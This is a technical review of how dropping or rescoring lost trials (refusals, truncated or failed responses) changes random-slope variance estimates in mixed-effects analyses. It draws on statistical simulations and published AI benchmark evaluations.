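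### The same dropping rule in every group

Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Different LGM-Based Methods with MAR and MNAR Dropout Data*, simulated 100 to 1,000 people measured on five occasions. Each person's score followed a straight line over time, with an average slope of 0.5 and a slope variance of 0.02. People were more likely to drop out for good when their current, unrecorded score was high, so the data were missing not at random. They compared standard maximum likelihood, which assumes data missing at random, with a Diggle–Kenward selection model, which adds an equation for the chance of dropping out.

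| Dropout | Bias in average slope, standard | Bias in average slope, selection model | Bias in slope variance, standard | Bias in slope variance, selection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.023 | −0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | −0.042 | −0.014 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| 20% | −0.077 | −0.021 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| 40% | −0.167 | −0.032 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

At 40% dropout, the standard method underestimated the average slope by a third, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 13% of datasets. It also overestimated the slope variance by about 35% (a bias of 0.007 on a true value of 0.02), although Li and colleagues conclude that the variance estimates were not extremely biased. The intervals for the slope variance contained the true value 94% of the time because they were wide. The typical error was 0.017, almost as large as the variance itself.

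The selection model removed most of the bias in the average slope but little of the bias in the slope variance. When the data were missing at random, it overestimated the slope variance by 0.006 at 40% dropout, while the standard method had no bias.

Grund, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2016), in *Multiple Imputation of Missing Covariate Values in Multilevel Models With Random Slopes*, found a similar contrast between averages and variances. They simulated 50 or 150 groups with 10 or 30 observations each. In one of their three studies, either the predictor or the outcome could be missing, with a probability that depended on both values. Deleting the incomplete observations lowered the estimated average slope by about 9% in the larger samples, but the estimate of the slope variance, whose true value was 0.01, was essentially unbiased. This is less reassuring for dropped trials, where the evaluator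 knows the condition and lacks only the outcome, because every method they tried gave biased results when only outcomes were missing and were not missing at random.

Each simulation used a single equation to determine missingness in all groups. Such a rule tends to shift all the slopes in the same direction by similar amounts, which changes their average more than their spread. With pass/fail trials, under the retention identity, such a rule can leave every slope unchanged, so the 35% overestimate should not be assumed to apply to logistic regressions.

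Small samples also bias the estimates upward. With 50 groups of 10 and a true slope variance of 0.01, deletion gave an average estimate of 0.016 even when outcomes were missing completely at random. Because variance estimates can't fall below zero, their average comes out too high. A rough calculation puts this effect at about 0.005, most of the 0.006 excess. A regression can therefore return many zeros and still overestimate a small slope variance on average.

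### Dropping that depends on the group's own slope

Dropping is more worrying when it differs between groups. Gottfredson, Sterba and Jackson (2017), in *Explicating the conditions under which multilevel multiple imputation mitigates bias*, simulated 1,000 people with four to eight measurements each. The chance that a measurement was missing depended on the person's random intercept and slope. The simulation compared two forms of multiple imputation but did not test deletion. In multiple imputation, the analyst replaces each missing value with a plausible value drawn from a statistical model, repeats this several times and averages the results.

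Imputation that included each person's random effects recovered nearly all the average effects to within 10%, but it was less accurate for the variances. The variance of the slopes over time was off by more than 10% when differences between people were small relative to the noise. A second slope variance was off by more than 10% in every condition of the main simulation, because the software could not include that random slope when imputing missing values. Bias also grew with the share of missing data.

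Gottfredson and colleagues attribute these results to how well the remaining data determine each person's intercept and slope. Four measurements determine them poorly, whereas hundreds of trials determine an AI system's slope fairly well. They expect imputation to correct less bias when outcomes fall into a few categories, because each observation then carries less information, but a large number of trials can make up for that.

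If systems with steep slopes lose more trials, but lose passes and failures at the same rate, their slope estimates become less precise but do not shift systematically.

That reasoning fails if the evaluator removes a system altogether. If slopes are normally distributed and the evaluator drops the 20% of systems with the most negative slopes, the SD of the remaining slopes is 24% smaller. A rule that excludes any system with too many unusable responses under the new wording could have this effect.

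Genbäck simulated 500 or 2,000 households of two people, with correlations of 0.3 between their slopes over time and their tendency to drop out. In one design, with 2,000 households, a standard regression overestimated an average slope of 1 by 0.06, and its 95% intervals contained the true slope in only 7% of datasets. Genbäck notes that estimated variances may be slightly biased but reports no figures for the slope variance. An earlier paper by Grilli and Rampichini, *Selection bias in linear mixed models* (2010), discusses bias in special cases but, according to Genbäck, derives no formulas for it.

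None of these simulations combined pass/fail outcomes, few groups, and trial dropping that depends on the outcome more strongly in some groups than in others. Evaluators with that combination have to rely on the retention identity or run their own simulation.

### Filling in missing outcomes

Imputation can bias the slope variance estimate upward or downward. Grund and colleagues tested an imputation model that let intercepts vary between groups but gave every group the same slope. When outcomes were missing, this model underestimated the slope variance by as much as 50%. An imputation model with random slopes did much better unless the true variance was very small.

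Their main warning concerns missing predictors, which are harder to impute. When predictors were missing, even an imputation model with random slopes overestimated small slope variances and underestimated large ones. Deletion gave nearly unbiased slope variances in the larger samples, though it lowered the average slope by 6% to 10% when the data were not missing completely at random. Evaluators rarely face this problem when the predictor is a prompt or a scaffold, because they set it themselves. It could arise with a measured predictor, such as the number of reasoning tokens, if some logs are missing.

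Speidel, Drechsler and Sakshaug (2017), in *Biases in multilevel analyses caused by cluster-specific fixed-effects imputation*, studied the opposite mistake. They simulated 30 groups of 15 to 50 observations, removed half the outcomes and filled them in using a separate regression line for each group. This method estimates each group's line on its own instead of pulling it towards the average. The estimated slope variance was too high in most settings, by a median of up to 50%, and never too low. The bias was larger with smaller groups and noisier data, but the number of groups did not affect it. Imputation with random slopes showed no significant bias.

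Filling in missing trials can make the estimated slope SD too low or too high, depending on the method. Suppose the true slope SD is 0.3, pass rates are near 50%, and a quarter of the 100 trials per system and condition are lost at random. Filling in the missing trials with the average pass rate across systems shrinks each slope by about a quarter, so the estimated SD is about 0.23. Drawing the missing outcomes from each system's own observed pass rate gives about 0.37, because the regression treats 75 real trials as 100 and subtracts too little noise.

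Speidel and colleagues also compared methods on real data from a German education survey. The slope variance was 0.087 using the available cases, 0.084 after imputation with random slopes, and 0.117 after imputation with separate lines.

### Standard errors that are too small

Data missing at random don't necessarily bias a correctly specified regression, but they can make its standard errors too small. In *Variance for Estimation and Prediction in Linear Mixed Effects Models Under MAR*, Tang (2025) simulated 40,000 clinical trials of a treatment with no effect. Every participant had a first follow-up score, but some missed the second. Those who missed it mostly had low first scores in the placebo group and high first scores in the treatment group.

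The regression corrects for this imbalance using the relationship between first and second scores, which it estimates as part of its variance parameters. If it overestimates the strength of that relationship, it corrects too much, which shifts the estimated treatment effect. The estimated treatment effect and variance parameters are therefore statistically dependent. The usual standard errors don't account for this dependence. This omission is harmless when data are missing completely at random, because the imbalance then averages out to zero.

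In the most unbalanced case, the usual method produced false positives in 8.3% of trials with 50 participants and 7.5% of trials with 500, instead of the intended 5%. The standard errors were about 12% and 9% too small, respectively. A larger sample does not remove the problem, because the ignored error shrinks no faster than the rest of the error. The Kenward–Roger method, a widely used small-sample correction, barely helped. Tang derived a formula that includes the dependence and lowered the false-positive rate for the 50-participant trials to between 5.2% and 5.5%.

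Estimates of the uncertainty in variance parameters can also be too low. For the parameter linking the two scores, a common formula that assumes normally distributed data gave a sampling variance of 0.0023, but the actual value was 0.0030.

Tang's simulation had continuous outcomes and no random slopes, so these percentages are not predictions for AI evaluations. The effect was also small in a real antidepressant trial with 172 patients, where the usual variance was at most about 3% too low. But a similar dependence could arise when some systems lose many trials under one wording, because the estimated slope variance then affects how much weight each system gets in the average.

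### Estimating a slope variance from 5 to 30 systems

Even without missing data, results from a few systems provide little information about how much systems in general differ. Suppose slopes follow a normal distribution, pass rates are near 50%, and the evaluator estimates a slope SD of 0.5. The chi-squared distribution behind Morris and Tang's formula for zero estimates also gives confidence intervals for the true SD.

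| Systems | 95% interval, 100 trials per system and condition | 95% interval, unlimited trials | Chance of a zero estimate if the true SD is 0.3, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 to 1.63 | 0.30 to 1.44 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.28 to 1.01 | 0.34 to 0.91 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.33 to 0.79 | 0.38 to 0.73 | 3% |
| 30 | 0.36 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.67 | under 1% |

With five systems, the interval runs from an effect that is nearly the same for every system to one where a difference of one SD multiplies the odds of passing by five. Running more trials barely narrows the interval, because the main source of uncertainty is which systems happened to be tested.

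Bayesian regressions use a prior distribution for the variance, which avoids estimates of exactly zero, but with few systems the prior can strongly influence the estimate. Grund and colleagues used a standard "least-informative" prior that implied variances of around 0.5. With 50 groups of 10 and a true slope variance of 0.01, the estimates averaged 0.033 when outcomes were missing completely at random and 0.042 when they were missing at random. The prior affected only the imputation step, but it helped raise the estimates to more than three times the true value. Rescaling the prior to fit the data removed the extra bias.

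In an evaluation with five or ten systems, the prior on the random-slope variance has more influence on the estimate because there are fewer groups to outweigh it. Dropping trials increases that influence, so the estimate may drift towards the centre of the prior after filtering, even if the filter removed trials at random. Fitting the full and filtered data under two different priors would show whether this happened.

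### Whether to fit every random slope

With so little information, evaluators may want to leave out some random slopes. Psycholinguists have debated whether to do this. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argue for fitting every random slope that the experimental design allows. Leaving out a slope that really varies makes the average effect look more certain than it is, which produces false positives. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2017), in *Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models*, reply that fitting slopes that barely vary reduces the chance of detecting real effects. They recommend keeping only the random effects that the data support.

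Leaving out random slopes when they are needed and including them when they are not can both cause substantial problems with eight systems and 100 trials per system and condition. If the true slope SD is 0.5, leaving them out cuts the standard error of the average effect from 0.20 to 0.10, and about a third of tests would then report an average effect when there is none. If the true slope SD is zero, including them reduces the chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 from about 85% to about 73%.

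Genbäck's simulation shows that the fullest structure can also be hard to fit. In two designs, slopes varied between households and between individuals, but regressions with both sets of slopes produced error messages in most datasets. A simpler version that ignored households corrected the average slope for dropout better. In one design, its intervals contained the true value 90% of the time, compared with 43% for the full version.

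An evaluator estimating the slope variance between systems has to keep that term in the model, since removing it fixes the variance at zero. The debate still matters for the other terms, such as slopes that vary by item. It also matters when a significance test determines whether the slope term stays, because the term is more likely to fail the test when there are fewer trials. The reported slope variance would then fall to zero after filtering even if the systems differed as much as before.

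Conclusions about slope variance can change in this way in real data. *To what degree does the missing-data technique influence the estimated growth* describes a study of students' learning strategies in which, on one scale, slope variance was significant under methods that assumed data missing at random, but not under deletion or methods that assumed data missing not at random. The average slope was similar under all of them. To keep such changes from affecting a comparison of retention rules, an evaluator can choose the random-effects structure once and use it for every version of the data.

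### When a shift is only noise

Filtering can change an estimate substantially even when the filter is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose eight systems have an estimated slope SD of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25), with 100 trials per system and condition. Dropping half the trials at random typically changes the variance estimate by about 0.13, so the new slope SD could easily be 0.35 or 0.62. Dropping only a tenth typically changes the variance estimate by about 0.04, and the new SD would usually be between 0.46 and 0.54.

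If the slope SD rises from 0.50 to 0.58, the variance increases by 0.09. That increase is about twice the typical noise if the filter removed a tenth of the trials, but well within the noise if it removed half.

Comparing the two confidence intervals is a poor test because the estimates come from the same systems and most of the same trials. In the example with a tenth of trials dropped, treating the estimates as independent would overstate the uncertainty of the change about sixfold, so real shifts would look like noise.

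It is better to measure the noise in the change directly. The evaluator can randomly delete as many trials from each system and condition as the filter dropped, refit the regression, and repeat this several hundred times. If the actual filter changed the slope variance more than nearly all the random deletions did, then which trials were dropped mattered, not just how many. This test covers only the systems in the evaluation. Five or ten systems give only a rough idea of whether the same filter would have a similar effect on others.

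## Published variance estimates for AI systems

Several published analyses of AI evaluations report the kind of variance estimates that dropped trials could distort. Cabrera and colleagues fitted explicit random slopes, as did Uppadhyay and colleagues. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fits them for the effect of a language model's size on its scores. A separate scaffold study, also with Hardy as first author, estimates language-model-by-scaffold interactions, which serve as random slopes when the condition is categorical. Other analyses fit only random intercepts for questions, domains or language models, which cannot show whether a condition affects some systems more than others.

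### Language models crossed with scaffolds

Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 trials from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests AI agents. The data cover nine benchmarks, 54 language models and 13 scaffolds, and every outcome is a pass or a fail. A language model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.

For each benchmark, a Bayesian logistic regression has a random intercept for every task, language model and scaffold, and for every pairing of two of these. A second regression pools the nine benchmarks and adds terms for the benchmark and its interactions. These are its main estimates for differences between language models, in log-odds:

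| Random term | Groups observed | SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 54 | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Language model × benchmark | 182 | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Language model × scaffold | 209 | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |
| Language model × scaffold × benchmark | 287 | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 |
| Language model × task | 18,856 | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |

Within one benchmark, the two scaffold interactions have a combined SD of 0.66. This gives a slope SD of 0.93 for a switch between two scaffolds, so the odds ratio for a language model one SD above average is 2.5 times the average odds ratio. The intervals are wide, and the general language-model-by-scaffold SD could be close to zero.

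The reliability formula given earlier for ranking language models assumed unlimited tasks. With $k$ tasks and $n$ scaffolds, it becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_z^2/n + \sigma_t^2/k + (\pi^2/3)/(nk)},$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance between language models, $\sigma_z^2$ the language-model-by-scaffold variance, $\sigma_t^2$ the language-model-by-task variance and $\pi^2/3$ the fixed residual variance of a logistic regression. For ranking fixed pairs of language model and scaffold, $\sigma_z^2$ counts as signal and moves into the numerator along with the variance between scaffolds. This makes a large difference. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability runs from 0.148 to 0.841 for language models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs.

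GAIA, a benchmark of 165 assistant tasks such as web research and reading spreadsheets, shows how much depends on $\sigma_z^2$. Language models account for 4.2% of the variance there, language-model-by-scaffold interactions for 7.9%, language-model-by-task interactions for 10.2% and the residual for 26.7%. With one scaffold, the reliability of the language-model ranking is

$$\frac{0.042}{0.042 + 0.079 + (0.102 + 0.267)/165} \approx 0.34.$$

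If a different retention rule halved the interaction variance and left the other variances unchanged, reliability would rise to 0.50, about what adding a second scaffold would achieve. If the rule doubled the interaction variance, reliability would fall to 0.21. The reliability for fixed pairs would stay at about 0.99 in both cases.

The retention identity can be used to work out how drastic such a rule would have to be. The residual share implies an interaction SD of about 1.0 on GAIA, and therefore a slope SD of about 1.4 between its two scaffolds. The slope variance can be halved only if the correlation between slopes and shifts is −0.71 or more negative. Even with a perfect negative correlation, the shifts would need an SD of 0.41, equal to the shift from deleting a third of one language model's failures under one scaffold only. The variance is easier to raise. Shifts with an SD of 0.7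 that are uncorrelated with the slopes would increase it by 25% and lower the reliability from 0.34 to 0.29. A real rule would probably also change $\sigma_u^2$, which could add to or offset these effects.

The fitting method can affect variance estimates as much as a drastic retention rule. In the Bayesian fit for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 coding tasks, language models account for 14.2% of the variance and their interaction with scaffolds for 13.0%. In a maximum-likelihood fit to the same data, the shares are 27.2% and 4.2%. With one scaffold, the formula gives a reliability of 0.52 using the Bayesian estimates and 0.85 using the maximum-likelihood estimates. The likely reason for the difference is that only two of the 24 language models ran with both scaffolds, giving 26 pairs in total. Comparisons of retention rules therefore need to use the same fitting method throughout.

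### Absent pairs and deleted benchmarks

In the HAL data, only 209 of the 702 possible pairs of language model and scaffold were run, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one benchmark. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 language models make up 14 pairs, so only one language model was run with both scaffolds and allows a direct comparison between them.

A regression can still separate the effects of language models and scaffolds if the data are connected. If language model A ran only with scaffold 1 and B only with scaffold 2, a difference in their scores could come from either the language models or the scaffolds. A third language model that ran with both scaffolds would connect the data. In the HAL data, nine language models ran on every benchmark, and one general-purpose scaffold ran on eight of the nine benchmarks. The ninth, Online Mind2Web, shares a browser scaffold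 with AssistantBench, which connects it to the others.

Even when the data are connected, the missing pairs may not be missing at random. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not by itself correct for selective evaluation or reporting. If developers skipped pairs they expected to work badly, the data would lack many of the most negative interactions, and the estimate of $\sigma_z^2$ would probably be too low.

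Hardy and colleagues do not report how HAL scored trials that crashed, ended in a refusal or ran out of budget. A coding agent that often crashes in one scaffold would have a large negative interaction with that scaffold if HAL counted crashes as failures, and perhaps none if HAL dropped those trials. The published interaction variance could therefore reflect differences in problem-solving, software compatibility or both.

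Hardy and colleagues refit the pooled regression many times, leaving out part of the data each time. When they left out one language model at a time, the language-model-by-scaffold share of the variance stayed between 0.6% and 1.2%. When they left out one benchmark–scaffold combination at a time, it ranged from 0.3% to 1.2%. They consider these changes small in absolute terms, but the changes are large enough to matter for rankings. With nine benchmarks, one scaffold, unlimited tasks and the other shares at their averages, a language-model-by-scaffold share of 0.3% gives a reliability of 0.83, and a share of 1.2% gives 0.68.

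Single trials had little influence on the estimates. A leave-one-out diagnostic flagged only 21 of the 29,923 trials, and 19 of those were a language model's only attempt at a task. This is only weak evidence that retention rules have little influence, because they can remove hundreds of similar trials at once and can shift the estimates in the same direction each time.

The closest analysis to a refit under another inclusion rule uses Harbor-Index, a supplementary dataset of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues kept the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks. When they raised the minimum to four or five tasks, which left ten or seven benchmarks respectively, the share of variance due to language models fell and the ranking of the models became less reliable. They suspect that the non-random selection of tasks contributed. But the minimum removes whole benchmarks rather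 than problematic trials, and they give no figures for its effect on the scaffold interaction.

In the Harbor-Index data, Hardy and colleagues counted a solution as a pass if the automatic checker failed it but a judge found that it solved the task. This scoring decision could also affect slopes. If checkers wrongly reject one scaffold's output more often than another's, the correction changes the scaffold effect by different amounts for different language models.

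### Random slopes on model size

*AI Cartography* fits a regression to data on more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face. The regression relates each language model's score on each of six benchmarks to the logarithm of its parameter count. The slope varies by benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment type (such as chat tuning or reduced numerical precision), and by combinations of these. It cannot vary by language model, because each has only one size.

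In the analysis, the squared average slope, $\beta^2$, is 1.12 times the sum of all the slope variances, so the slope SD is 94% of the average slope. The published variances imply that a tenfold increase in size adds about 11 points to a score on average, with a slope SD of about 10 points. If the slopes are normally distributed, about one in seven of them would be negative. Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of the slope variance, differences between contributors for 17% and differences between architectures for 13%.

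These slopes also depend on the main regression's assumption that random intercepts and slopes are uncorrelated. The regression's size variable equals zero at one billion parameters, and when the correlation is fixed at zero, the choice of zero point can affect the slope variances, as with re-centring. A version with free correlations raised the contributor slope variance from 17.75 to 38.53 (from 4.2 to 6.2 points in SD). Hardy, Reuel and colleagues did not rely on that version because the fit was singular, meaning that the data could not support all of its variances and correlations.

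The regression excluded six of the 4,287 language models because they had no positive size on record. Its inputs are benchmark scores, so the leaderboard's scoring rules had already determined how unreadable or missing answers counted. The regression kept language models that their developers later withdrew. Contributor groups are defined partly by availability, so one account's withdrawn and available language models can fall into separate groups. Removing the withdrawn ones could therefore change the contributor slope variance as well as the sample size.

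The robustness checks vary the grouping and the fitting method but keep the same retention rule. For example, contributors explain more variance than architectures across groupings that range from 714 to 1,163 contributor groups. That comparison uses regressions without slopes, so it does not directly test the slope variances.

A separate analysis of individual answers estimates how strongly model size predicts a general ability shared by the six benchmarks. This slope has a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the slope on raw scores, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.97 is based on variation in the average slope across random subsets of questions, so it shows only that the average barely depends on which random subset is used. Different contributors' language models could still improve with size at different rates, and the average could change if questions were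 dropped for reasons related to the answers.

### Analyses with random intercepts only

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is the full publication behind NIST's February summary. It tests 22 language models on three benchmarks, using mixed-effects regressions with question difficulty as a random effect. According to NIST's summary, this separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

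The tested language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, but their results varied in different ways. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. When the task was to judge whether arguments are logically valid, the questions were closer in difficulty, but answers to the same question varied more from run to run.

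NIST's summary does not mention how refusals or failed requests were counted, which could easily affect this split. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly in eight runs and refuses in two. Its results on that question are inconsistent if refusals count as failures, but look perfectly consistent if the evaluator deletes them.

Luettgau and colleagues also use nested intercepts in two of the worked examples for HiBayES. One compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Each language model has an intercept, as does each domain (coding or reasoning) within a language model and each benchmark within a domain. The domain variance therefore combines differences in the two language models' relative strengths with any gap between coding and reasoning that they share. Separating the two would require a common domain effect plus a language-model-by-domain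 interaction.

The priors in these examples favour small differences. The prior for the domain SD puts 95% of its probability below 0.2, while Claude's estimated accuracies of 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning are 1.78 apart in log-odds. With only two domains, the prior could mask much of a retention rule's effect on the estimated domain variance. Luettgau and colleagues used only the first run on each item, whether or not the answer was correct. They report accuracies under this rule but do not compare variances with and without the later runs.

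In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied variation from the scoring process. The safety test used 144 responses, one from each of four language models to each of 36 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Messing dropped three refusals and had three AI judges classify the other 141 responses as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified each response eight times under every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperature settings, for a total of 50,760 judgments.

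The interaction between response and judge was the largest component, at 43.9% of the variance. Prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The interaction's share was 87% on the log-odds scale, so even percentages are comparable only on the same scale. Refitting without each judge in turn gave shares between 33% and 45% on the linear scale. This interaction measures how much the judges disagree about particular responses, not how much the effect of a condition differs between systems.

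The three dropped refusals are only 2% of the responses, but they could still affect the variance estimate. Judges agreed on most responses, and the interaction came mainly from the 6% (about eight responses) where they disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. Including the dropped refusals would raise the interaction variance by about a third if judges disagreed about them as much as they did about those eight, and would lower it by about 2% if all the judges agreed on them.

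### Repeated runs and overdispersion

Pass counts often vary more than they would if every trial were independent, because repeated runs on the same item tend to have the same result. This extra variation is called overdispersion. Beta-binomial regression allows for it by drawing the pass probability behind each count from a beta distribution. For $m$ runs with an average pass probability $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between runs, the variance of the count is

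$$m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

With one run per item, the term in brackets is 1 and there is no overdispersion to estimate. With five runs and a correlation of 0.3, the term is 2.2.

Ignoring overdispersion can create a false slope variance. Suppose each system attempts 20 items five times under each of two wordings and passes about half the trials. Each system also has strengths on particular items, separate from the difficulty that all systems share. These strengths raise the correlation between its runs on the same item to 0.3 and do not carry over between wordings. A regression that treats the 100 trials per cell as independent underestimates the sampling noise and reports a slope SD of about 0.31, even if wording has the same average effect on every system. Keeping three runs per item lowers this false SD to 0.28, and keeping one removes it. Dropping repeats can therefore change the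 estimated slope variance even when the choice of which to drop is unrelated to the outcome.

A beta-binomial regression can avoid this error if the evaluator gives it a separate count for each item. If the evaluator instead sums the counts across items, leaving one count per system and wording, the regression cannot distinguish overdispersion from real differences in slopes.

Hardy and colleagues tried a related solution, a random effect for each trial, which Harrison (2015) had compared with beta-binomial models for ecological data. Adding this term did not materially change Hardy and colleagues' reliability estimates. But most combinations of language model, scaffold and task in the HAL data ran only once, so the regression could not separate run-to-run variation from an interaction between all three.

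### The missing direct test

None of these analyses reports a slope or interaction variance for AI systems re-estimated under several rules for which trials to keep. The deletions by Hardy and colleagues show how much the variance depends on particular benchmarks, scaffolds and language models, but not whether it would change if refusals were counted as failures instead of being dropped. Slopes fitted separately to each system, such as the task-length slopes from the evaluation organisation METR, are a less direct test because their spread includes sampling noise.

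A direct test of how dropped trials change a variance estimate needs a record of every trial that started, with the system, condition, item, run number, raw output, and the reason the trial ended. The evaluator could then fit the same regression with refusals, truncated runs and invalid answers counted as failures, and refit it after deleting them, one category at a time. Continuing a random sample of the truncated runs under a larger limit would show how many of them pass.

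The test could reasonably start with GAIA, where 13 language models in the HAL data ran with both scaffolds, compared with two on SWE-bench Verified Mini and one on USACO. Hardy and colleagues have published the task-level outcomes and their code. The test would also need the end state of each trial and any trials HAL removed before publishing the outcomes.

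## Which trials published evaluations lose

Few evaluations publish enough about their lost trials to show whether the losses were uneven in the way that changes a slope variance estimate. Where records exist, the total loss is often only a few per cent of trials, but most of it comes from one system.

### One system behind most of the failures

*The LALA Benchmark* gave 17 systems up to ten rewordings of each of 222 questions and collected 36,227 responses, of which 860 (2.4%) were generation failures. One system, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, accounted for 757 of the failures and lost 35.5% of its responses. Claude Fable 5 lost 47, Gemma 4 26B lost 29 and GPT-OSS 120B lost 27. The other 13 systems lost none.

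The main analysis scored every failure as zero. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, Ministral Reasoning earned 19.3% of the available marks, while Ministral Instruct, a system of the same size from the same family, earned 27.9%. A second analysis dropped the 757 failures, along with the 23 questions that Ministral Reasoning did not answer in any wording. On the remaining 199 questions, Ministral Reasoning scored higher than Ministral Instruct, 29.8% to 28.3%.

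Whether failures count as zero or are dropped also changes how much the benefit of reasoning training seems to differ between model families. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning system built on DeepSeek V3, scored 3.5 points higher than V3, and neither had any failures. Ministral Reasoning scored 8.6 points lower than Ministral Instruct when failures counted as zero, and 1.5 points higher when they were dropped. The two families' effects therefore differ by 12.1 points when failures count as zero and by 2.0 when they are dropped, though two families are too few to estimate a slope variance.

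Dropping the failures does not necessarily recover the score that Ministral Reasoning would have earned. Human experts marked a separate run that used the original wordings, and none of these four systems left a blank in it. In that run, Ministral Reasoning scored 5.2 points below Ministral Instruct, and R1 scored 8.6 points above V3, so the two differences were 13.8 points apart. The comparison between runs is loose because they had different judges and wordings, and Ministral Reasoning ran at a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Still, the results of the separate run look more like those of the analysis that scored failures as zero than those of the analysis that dropped them.

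Other systems' scores on the same questions give some idea of how the lost responses would have scored. The published averages imply that Ministral Instruct scored about 24% on the 23 questions that Ministral Reasoning never answered, compared with 28.3% on the rest. Those questions were only slightly harder, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the failures. The failed records contained token identifiers but no readable text, which suggests a technical fault.

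By contrast, a safety filter caused all 47 of Claude Fable 5's failures, which included every rewording of three questions. One of these questions asks for a linguistic analysis of a nonsense sentence. The 17 systems averaged 50%, 32% and 0% on the original wordings of these questions. Fable had the highest overall score in the study, so the filter probably blocked some good answers to the first two.

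### Solutions cut off at a token limit

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested whether a system's internal activity reveals which of its answers are wrong. Three systems attempted school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. The analysis left out 1,682 of 63,876 solutions, all but six because they hit a token limit.

Llama 3.1 8B produced 73% of the truncated solutions. On MATH, it lost 645 of 7,500 solutions in the training split (8.6%) and 534 of 5,000 in the test split (10.7%). Dropping them lowered its error rate from 0.371 to 0.312 in the training split and from 0.548 to 0.494 in the test split.

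Gulati and Wunder report the counts and error rates for every system on each dataset, which is enough to apply the retention identity. Here the condition is the switch from GSM8K to MATH, and a system's slope is the resulting change in its log-odds of a correct answer. These are the values for the test splits, calculated from unrounded figures:

| System | Truncated on GSM8K (of 1,319) | Truncated on MATH (of 5,000) | Slope, truncated runs as failures | Shift $d_s$ | Slope, truncated runs dropped |
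|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | 117 | −1.37 | 0.12 | −1.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 51 | −1.47 | 0.04 | −1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 534 | −1.67 | 0.17 | −1.51 |
| **SD** | | | **0.15** | **0.07** | **0.13** |

Llama has the steepest drop in performance and also gains most from deletion, so dropping the truncated solutions brings the systems' slopes closer together. After subtracting sampling noise, the slope SD falls from about 0.11 to 0.08, roughly halving the variance. Three systems are far too few to estimate either variance reliably, but the shifts in log-odds are clear. Deleting Llama's 534 truncated MATH solutions moved its log-odds by 0.22, while deleting the same number at random would typically move them by about 0.01. The shifts in the training splits follow the same order, with 0.23 for Llama, 0.13 for Gemma and 0.05 for Qwen.

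The slopes reflect the test settings as well as the difficulty of the problems. The systems had 2,048 tokens per solution on GSM8K and 4,096 on MATH, and they ran at lower numerical precision on MATH. Different token limits would have truncated different solutions.

The calculation also assumes that every truncated solution was a failure. That is true by definition if the target is performance within the token limit, but not if it is performance with as many tokens as the system needs. In a calibration run, 37% of Llama's truncated problems were still unfinished after 12,288 tokens, three times the original limit. Gulati and Wunder conclude that the system was failing to stop rather than writing long solutions. But the remaining 63% apparently finished, and the record does not include their outcomes. Llama solved 51% of the MATH test problems that it completed within the limit. If it would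 have solved about the same share of the truncated ones with more tokens, dropping them would leave its log-odds of success with as many tokens as it needs almost unbiased.

Truncation was even more lopsided in a study of AI coaches for dental hygiene students. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 synthetic examples and tested the six resulting systems on the same 200 scenarios. All 35 truncated responses came from Qwen, with none after training on 1,000 examples, 24 after 2,000 and 11 after 3,800. In nearly all of them, Qwen gave its feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text until it hit the limit.

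Five AI judges rated the responses on seven qualities, such as correctness and relevance. The main analysis scored truncated responses as they were, and a second analysis dropped them. DeShong and colleagues counted a difference between Granite and Qwen as supported only if several judges agreed on it and none found the opposite. With 2,000 training examples, Granite was better on relevance and on following instructions when truncated responses were included, but neither difference was supported when they were dropped. With 3,800 examples, neither analysis supported any difference, though dropping truncated responses reduced the number of combinations of judge and quality in which Granite led from 29 to 26 out of 35.

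The relationship between truncation and score varied with the quality being scored and the judge. For following instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave truncated responses an average of 0.27 and complete responses from the same two versions of Qwen an average of 0.96. For correctness, Granite-4.2-30B gave both groups 0.94. If those averages hold for each version, dropping truncated responses raises Qwen's instruction-following score from Sonnet by about 0.08 after 2,000 training examples and 0.04 after 3,800, but leaves its correctness score from Granite unchanged. Dropping truncated responses can therefore distort the effect of training size on one measure and not on another. DeShong and colleagues trained each version only once, so the 12% truncation rate after 2,000 examples could be peculiar to that training run.

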